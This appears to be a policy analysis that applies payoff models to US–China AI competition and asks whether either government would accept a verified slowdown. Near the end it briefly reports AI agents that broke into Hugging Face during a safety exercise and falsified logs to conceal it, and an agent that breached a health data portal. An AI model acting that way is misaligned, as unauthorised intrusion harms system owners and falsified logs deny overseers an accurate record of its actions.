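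*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that many Chinese observers apply this logic to American proposals for a slowdown, which they see as a way to keep the American lead. Amodei gave them some reason to by combining his proposal with a call for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would lose less by stopping if it had no such hope.

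The payoff model seems to predict the opposite, because the weaker side in it has more to gain from a pause. But the model assumes a pause that leaves neither country behind, while a freeze at today's levels would be worse for China because it would keep China behind.

In the earlier example, a freeze was worth −10 to China, so China would prefer it to the race at any level of risk. Suppose instead that a freeze is worth −40, because the United States keeps its chip controls and continues to profit from its better models. The table shows China's payoffs when the risk of losing control is 1 per cent and when it is 5 per cent.

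| China's position | 1% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Race with a 20% chance of winning** | −29 | −64 |
| **Freeze at today's gap** | −40 | −40 |
| **Limit at equal levels** | 0 | 0 |
| **Race with a 50% chance of winning** | 16 | −21 |

In the model, at a 1 per cent risk, China prefers the race to a freeze but prefers an equal limit to the race. Once it had caught up, the race would be worth 16 to it, and it would prefer the race to the equal limit as well, which would give it Deadlock preferences. Beijing could therefore sincerely promise to accept restraint at parity and still break that promise after reaching it.

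At a 5 per cent risk, China would rather accept the freeze than race to the finish, but it might still turn the freeze down in the hope of a better offer. Suppose that, by waiting, it either catches up and gets an equal limit or falls back into the race, with a payoff of −64. Waiting is better than the freeze if China thinks its chance of catching up in time is above 37.5 per cent. In this case the United States would also want the limit at parity, so China's refusal could lead to an agreement later, provided nobody had built superintelligence in the meantime.

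So it matters how large a risk Beijing sees. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *New York Times* report, describes Chinese officials and experts who think AI is unlikely to overpower the state, because the authorities could cut off the internet or a city's electricity and have long experience of suppressing threats. That suggests an estimate nearer 1 per cent than 5, though the account is second-hand and predates the November article in *Qiushi*.

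Other Chinese experts are much more worried. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a warning that AI could replace humankind and cause its extinction. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, chose its examples to encourage cooperation, so they show that such views exist in China but not how common they are.

### Which limit would China refuse?

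In these payoffs, the main prize is beating the other country, which does not fit China's emphasis on diffusion. The earlier variant that combines doubts about decisive advantage with shared benefits of 30 fits better. In that variant, winning is worth 50 and coming second is worth 20.

With a 20 per cent chance of winning, China would value the race at 26 before counting the risk of disaster. It would therefore prefer the race to a halt on all AI progress as long as it estimated that risk at below about 2.8 per cent. China would then have Deadlock preferences, even though it is the underdog and has little interest in dominating anyone.

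China would do better under a ban on superintelligence that preserved the full benefit of 30 than in the race, whatever the level of risk. The United States, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, would value the race at 44 before risk and would refuse the same ban if the risk were below about 1.5 per cent. If narrower AI could deliver only part of the benefit, the ban would be less attractive to China too. A government that mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy has good reason to refuse a general halt, but much less reason to refuse a ban on superintelligence alone.

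If the risk were low enough, China would still be tempted to race alone, because the model assumes that a country is certain to win if its rival has stopped. In practice, a country that is behind and short of chips might need years to benefit from an American pause, and the United States could resume work when it noticed that China had continued. An unverified American pause would also be a poor test of Beijing's preferences, because China might keep going only to catch up.

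### Chips, rules and open models

Beijing's treatment of American chips suggests that it expects a long competition. By May 2026, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. Fudan University reports that Nvidia had not delivered any. Trump said China had held back because "they want to develop their own".

The Fudan researchers put more of the blame on American conditions. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese buyers worry about tampering and back doors. Paying part of the price to the US government would also have meant accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain.

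In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes an argument within China over American AI chips. The leading AI companies want them because Chinese chips are no real substitute for some work. Security officials accept them only as a stopgap while China builds its own. Beijing slowed earlier purchases while the two sides argued over whether buying the chips would deepen China's dependence. Aidan Powers-Riggs adds in the same forum that buying H200s would tie China more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan.

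If Beijing expected superintelligence within a few years and thought the winner would dominate the loser, it should want 750,000 advanced chips at once and worry about dependence later. Its slow purchases suggest that it does not see the contest that way. But refusing the chips hurts China less than it seems to, because its companies could also rent American chips in other countries, at least until the November restrictions. A fear of back doors would also explain the refusal.

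China has meanwhile built up its own supply of AI chips. Fudan University reports that Chinese companies made more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped within the country in 2025. DeepSeek's V4 model can run on Huawei's chips. This investment is consistent with all three games, because in each one a country that may lose access to foreign chips needs its own.

Self-reliance could still change the game over time. It improves China's chances of winning, which in the model makes a joint halt less attractive to it. It also weakens a possible bargain in which the United States relaxes its chip controls in return for a Chinese limit on AI, because China would give up less to buy American chips as its own improve.

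Chinese AI rules restrict what companies offer to the public more than how capable their models become. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that the binding rules apply to companies providing generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Some of these companies must pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. Most of these rules seem not to apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

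The safety framework of September 2026 comes closer to addressing the dangers of superintelligence. It covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to stay inside a laboratory and watch. China's rules show that Beijing will burden its own companies for political control, so it does not put the AI race above everything else, but they are not evidence that it would accept a joint limit on capability.

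Chinese companies also release many of their models openly, for anyone to download and modify. This is weak evidence of what China would do if it caught up with the US. A country seeking a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best models secret, but a follower gives away less by publishing because its rival already has something better. A follower can also benefit from publishing. The Fudan researchers describe developers around the world building on cheap Chinese models, which may spread Chinese tools and cloud services too. If a Chinese company took the lead, both it and the government might prefer secrecy.

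### Global governance and the CICIR proposal

Beijing's calls for global governance are compatible with continued racing. Thorbecke reports that at a BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi asked for an "open ecosystem for AI" and a "consensus-based" framework of rules. The Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A consensus requirement would prevent the United States from writing the rules alone and let China block any limit it disliked.

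Chinese experts have worried that safety rules could become another way to hold their country back. One expert cited in the newsletter AI Safety China warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. This is the follower's reasoning about a freeze, applied to safety rules.

Some prominent Chinese figures have gone further and asked for a slower pace. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush towards disaster. He also wanted an effective international body to coordinate AI governance. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), is headlined "Better slow than sorry". People's Daily is the party's main newspaper, so its editors evidently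 found the opinion acceptable, though that doesn't make it policy.

In September 2026 Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, suggested shared terms on when AI developers should slow or halt training. This is closer to a joint limit than anything in the official plans, because it concerns building more capable systems.

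Liu's approach would suit a follower better than an immediate freeze. If each country had to stop when it reached a dangerous capability, the leader would probably have to stop first, and the follower could keep working until it reached the same point. China could therefore support the idea either because it wanted to catch up or because it sincerely feared losing control of AI. The two motives would lead it to act differently later, when its own laboratories reached the stopping point.

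It is also unclear whom Liu speaks for. CICIR has close links to the Ministry of State Security, and its scholars may be testing an idea for officials or offering their own. The evidence would be much stronger if Chinese negotiators proposed the same terms and agreed to let inspectors check Chinese data centres.

### How little outsiders can see

American officials told reporters about the November restrictions, but foreign observers have no comparable account of the Chinese argument over the H200. Lee expects outsiders to learn which side is winning by watching how many chips arrive and what companies use them for. This evidence shows what Beijing decided, but Beijing could have made the same decision for several different reasons.

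Suppose an observer starts with a 50 per cent probability that China would refuse even an equal, verified ban on superintelligence. The observer thinks the slow chip purchases are 40 per cent likely if China would refuse the ban and 60 per cent likely if it would accept. Seeing those purchases lowers the observer's probability of refusal to 40 per cent, or only to 45 per cent if there is an even chance that they had nothing to do with the race.

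The Chinese record supports a fairly confident judgment that Beijing would refuse to halt AI progress in general, because a halt would defeat its repeatedly stated economic aims. It would probably also refuse a freeze that kept it behind. Whether it would accept a ban on superintelligence if the two countries were at equal levels is close to an open question, since none of its official plans addresses such a ban.

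Whether China races could also depend on what it thinks the United States is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the belief that there is a race spreads. American officials have so little access to Chinese leaders' discussions that they would then struggle to tell whether those leaders had wanted to race from the beginning.

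## Talks and proposals to slow down, 2024 to 2026

Talks give each government a chance to find out what the other wants. American and Chinese officials or leaders discussed AI at five main meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. They agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, to involve people in other major military decisions, and to contact each other about AI incidents. The most direct test of Deadlock would be for one government to offer the other a verified limit on how fast both build more capable AI. As far as outsiders know, neither has done so.

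### Geneva and Peru, 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The US National Security Council called the discussion "candid and constructive" (Watson 2024, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*), and the Chinese side called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). But the delegations issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules.

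Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in 2026 that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

If Sullivan is right that Chinese officials suspected a trap, the Geneva talks are weak evidence of which game China is playing. Officials who expect a limit to bind China but not the United States think they are choosing between racing and being left behind, and in all three games a government in that position races. The suspicion had some basis, since Sullivan himself had said in 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

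Sullivan also recalls that Chinese officials found loss of control a rather abstract danger, with little bearing on how AI was spreading in China. In the payoff model, that means a low p, which makes Deadlock more likely. But Daniel Remler, who joined the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were as ignorant of the risks, or as uninterested in AGI, as they claimed. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power. The Los Angeles Times adds that Beijing has often won concessions in negotiations by presenting itself as the weaker party. Pretending not to worry about AI could serve the same purpose.

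In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The agreement weakens his claim about traps, because China accepted a limit that the United States wanted just six months after Geneva. But it probably forbade only what neither side wanted to do, since few leaders would want a computer to decide when to launch their missiles. It did not cover other military uses of AI or limit how capable AI could become.

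### Beijing, May 2026

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they preferred a more hands-off approach. According to AI Safety China, the two governments did not engage directly on AI safety for two years.

Anthropic's new model, Mythos, helped to end the freeze. It was so good at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic restricted access to it. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May.

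The summit achieved little on AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and possibly working on them together, according to The Next Web, but they signed no framework. Four days after the summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). CSIS found no similar American announcement at the time, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements.

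According to the American account, the leaders did not discuss chip controls, which had dominated the Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the dialogue should leave out chip controls too. They propose a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, on matters such as cybersecurity and unreliable AI systems. Each delegation would include technical experts as well as senior officials, a lesson they draw from the stalled Geneva meeting.

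An agenda like that would make the talks easier to sustain. It would also remove the most obvious American concession, and the two governments would not discuss the one question whose answer could show whether either of them is in Deadlock.

### The September dialogue and the incident channel

Asia Times (2026) reported that, even before the next round, state media and commentators in China thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. China has little reason to make concessions if it sees American proposals as a sign of weakness, as these commentators did, or as a trap, as Chinese officials apparently did in 2024.

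Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York on 20 September (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but it was only the first of Trump's presidency.

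Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the outcomes the White House announced. The two countries set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese text, which is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout, although the White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead.

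Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not explain which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

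The two governments were much more precise about trade than about AI. The White House announced that China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years, and that each side would get better tariff treatment on $30 billion of goods. This shows that the two governments could agree on numbers when a deal suited both. It doesn't prove that either wanted a vague agreement on AI, because AI risk is harder to measure than coal.

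Like shared safety research, an incident channel could make the race safer for both countries without slowing either down, so agreeing to one is not evidence against Deadlock.

A safer race can also make a halt less attractive. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the United States is in Deadlock when the risk is below 7.2 per cent. If the channel cut the risk from 7.5 to 7 per cent, the value of the race to the United States would rise from −2.8 to 2.1, and a government that had wanted a joint halt would prefer to race. The cut in risk would still benefit both countries, but it would not bring a treaty closer.

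### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to involve people in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

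The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". China's Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The evidence for the military rule is therefore Bessent's statement, which Beijing has not publicly contradicted.

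TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The governments would have to define a major operation and decide how much human involvement is enough, such as whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

These details determine how much each country would give up under the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. The United States has similar ambitions. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Both militaries would give up some of the speed they want if officers had to approve every strike, but almost none if one general could approve a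 whole campaign in advance.

The agreement does not slow AI development under either interpretation. Bessent called military control and "the SI race" very different matters, and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." The United States had further restricted China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ, he did not say what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. He also repeated there that "whoever wins SI wins". The two remarks are easiest to reconcile if the guardrails do not restrict the race.

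After the summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This is more revealing than his remark about guardrails because it suggests a rough limit on what he would give up. Investors value AI companies largely for what they expect future models to earn, so a halt would probably cost far more than he would accept. The comment therefore fits a Deadlock driven more by economic growth than by dominance. But a president has good reason to reassure investors on television, and Trump was not responding to an offer from China.

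### Two proposals for slowing down

As far as we know, none of these meetings addressed whether both countries should build AI more slowly. Two documents from outside government did. "Pacing the Frontier" is a letter from July 2026, and "We Must Pace the Frontier" is an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 12 September.

Amodei discusses two kinds of slowdown. Democracies could slow down by themselves, but only by as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. A country with a six-month lead could spend up to six months on extra safety work. He also wants what he calls global pacing, which he says "will require cooperation with China" (quoted in Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

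Only global pacing would test whether US–China competition is a Deadlock. A leading country can use its lead time for safety work without asking anything of its rival and still expect to win, so it never has to choose between both countries racing and both holding back.

The two parts of the plan also conflict. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", partly by continuing to deny China the best chips, so that they have time to slow down. But denying China chips makes it harder to get Chinese cooperation on global pacing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while Washington restricts its computing power. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Triolo similarly complains that an earlier policy memo from Anthropic does not explain how safety talks would survive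 tougher restrictions.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations proposes the opposite approach, loosening the chip controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. This form of issue linkage rewards China for agreeing, which makes sense if China is the reluctant side or is holding out for better terms.

In the earlier example, with a 5 per cent risk and an 80 per cent American chance of winning, the race is worth 21.5 to the United States and a freeze that preserves its lead is worth 25. The United States could therefore give up as much as 3.5 in a concession on chips and still do no worse than in the race. A limit that put both countries at equal levels would be worth nothing to the United States, so it would want a concession itself before agreeing.

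Amodei gave more detail about cooperation on 23 September, when he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the United Nations Security Council. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify that others were keeping their promises, followed by a global alert system. This would let them practise verification on limits they readily accept, but it might not prepare them for a limit on AI capability, because a country would have far more to gain by cheating.

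Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. His statement undercuts the usual claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down. It is only weak evidence about the American government, which had neither ordered the slowdown nor made it conditional on China's actions.

### How the two governments replied

Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown on 13 September, within a day of Amodei's essay, saying that the United States was leading China and that the winner of the AI race "wins". The next day he called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Later that month he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

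On 24 September, hours before his talks with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was China's position too. He was almost certainly talking about leaving the rules as they were, not offering to freeze AI at its present level, because he went on to say that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice).

Trump's warning about China, like his older objections to regulation, applies only if the United States slows down alone. He did not discuss a verified slowdown in both countries. A president who wanted joint restraint might have replied that the United States would slow down if China did. In November, Trump came a little closer to that position when he said that both countries wanted moderate regulations.

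Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied to Amodei on 14 September, calling for all parties to work together and warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both objected to the essay's measures to hold China back. Guo did not say whether Beijing would slow down if the United States did too.

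Xi was more conciliatory in Washington, though he did not propose a slowdown either. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that he wanted the competition to be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. After the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to a summary of his briefing in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*.

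Xi and Wang both rejected the idea of a race that one country wins outright. A country that is behind would not want such a race, whichever game it was in. Xi's image also has both countries still running, which fits China's apparent wish to keep developing AI without either side gaining a decisive advantage. But he may have been describing relations in general, so the image is weak evidence.

### An offer that neither government has made

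Neither government appears to have proposed verified mutual restraint, so there is no record of either refusing it. Amodei runs a company, and Liu Chong, who suggested shared terms for halting training, works at a think tank. Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected containment, but nobody had offered either of them a specific limit that would bind both countries and be verified by inspectors.

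The table compares the talks and the replies with the five tests.

| Test | What happened, 2024 to 2026 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer to an offer of verifiable mutual restraint** | Neither government is known to have made such an offer | Nothing direct |
| **Conduct when the rival restrains** | Neither government stopped | Nothing |
| **Private records** | People who attended the Geneva talks recall Chinese officials distrusting limits and doubting the danger | Distrust fits all three games; doubt about the danger makes Deadlock more likely |
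| **What policy depends on** | Trump cites China as a reason not to slow down, but names no Chinese step that would change his mind | Slight evidence against a stag hunt |
| **Costly acts** | Both governments agreed to a channel and to human control of weapons, at little cost so far | Nothing |

The absence of an offer is some evidence for Deadlock, because in a stag hunt each government would gain by finding out whether the other was willing to stop. Suppose the chance that neither would make an offer in two and a half years is 95 per cent in a Deadlock, 70 per cent in a prisoner's dilemma and 50 per cent in a stag hunt. An observer who first thought the three games equally likely should then put Deadlock at 44 per cent, the prisoner's dilemma at 33 and the stag hunt at 23. A refusal is stronger evidence, and raised Deadlock to 56 per cent in the earlier example. The absence of an offer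 may be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because both governments may have paid little attention to the question before 2026, or may have made offers in secret.

American officials may also want a larger lead before they consider a slowdown. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would put the United States far enough ahead to slow down. When Qian asked how far ahead that was, nobody had a clear answer.

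Qian argues that the lead considered large enough keeps growing because people worry about China for reasons that have little to do with its best models. For example, they point to China's engineers, although of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. They also point to its abundant electricity, which can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips. If no lead is ever large enough, a policy of slowing down once the United States is safely ahead has the same result as never slowing down. An observer would find it hard to distinguish a government with this fear from one in Deadlock.

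The payoff model suggests one way to tell them apart. Fear that China is catching up is a good argument against slowing down alone, but it is also an argument for a treaty. At a 5 per cent risk, the United States should prefer a joint halt once its chance of winning falls below about 65 per cent. So politicians who really think China may win should be among the keenest on a limit that binds both countries. If they show no interest in one, they may think China would cheat, or they may want the race for some other reason.

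### Did Mythos and the agent incidents change minds?

American officials became much more willing to discuss AI with China during 2026. They may have come to believe that AI could escape human control, or they may have found agreements that didn't require them to give anything up.

Mythos mostly raised a different fear, that people would misuse AI. Before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the newest models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of large-scale attacks on American banks. It expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Fear of misuse can strengthen the case for racing, as it does for Bessent.

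The agent incidents later in the year were closer to loss of control. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo named such unauthorised access as a likely reason to use the new channel, so the September agreement addresses a form of the danger that the Chinese delegates had dismissed in Geneva.

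Public statements changed as well. In 2024 the Chinese delegates had treated runaway AI as an academic problem, but in September 2026 Xi promised to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg notes that this promise closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier, and that it let Beijing appear more responsible than Washington. Trump's statements changed later, and the Hugging Face break-in alone does not seem to have persuaded him. In September he still wanted to leave AI policy unchanged, and only in November did he say he worried that the technology "may be too super".

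Trump also had political reasons to sound more careful by then. KJZZ reports that he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of a growing number of technology outages, and that voters from both parties had opposed unlimited data centres in the midterm elections. He still promoted data centres and threatened to penalise companies that built them abroad.

Even if the American government had come to see AI as more dangerous, the game might still have been Deadlock. Suppose it had put the risk of losing control at 1 per cent and now puts it at 5. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the value of racing falls from about 60 to 21.5, but the government still prefers racing to a joint halt. It has much more reason to want safety measures, because halving the risk is worth about 24 to it at the higher estimate, compared with 5 at the lower one. The American record in 2026 looks much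 like this, with growing interest in hotlines and guardrails but no sign of interest in stopping. However, it would look the same if officials' view of the risk had not changed and they had simply agreed to measures that required no sacrifice.

Only measures that require a sacrifice can provide evidence to separate the two explanations. Some American politicians want to go much further than the administration. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met on 3 December with six companies that had signed a domestic safety accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

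By the end of the year the companies will also announce how they plan to stop their models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". This responds to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and will require some money and effort from the companies, so it is modest evidence that the administration takes loss of control more seriously than before. None of the steps announced on 3 December limits how capable the companies' models may become or involves China.
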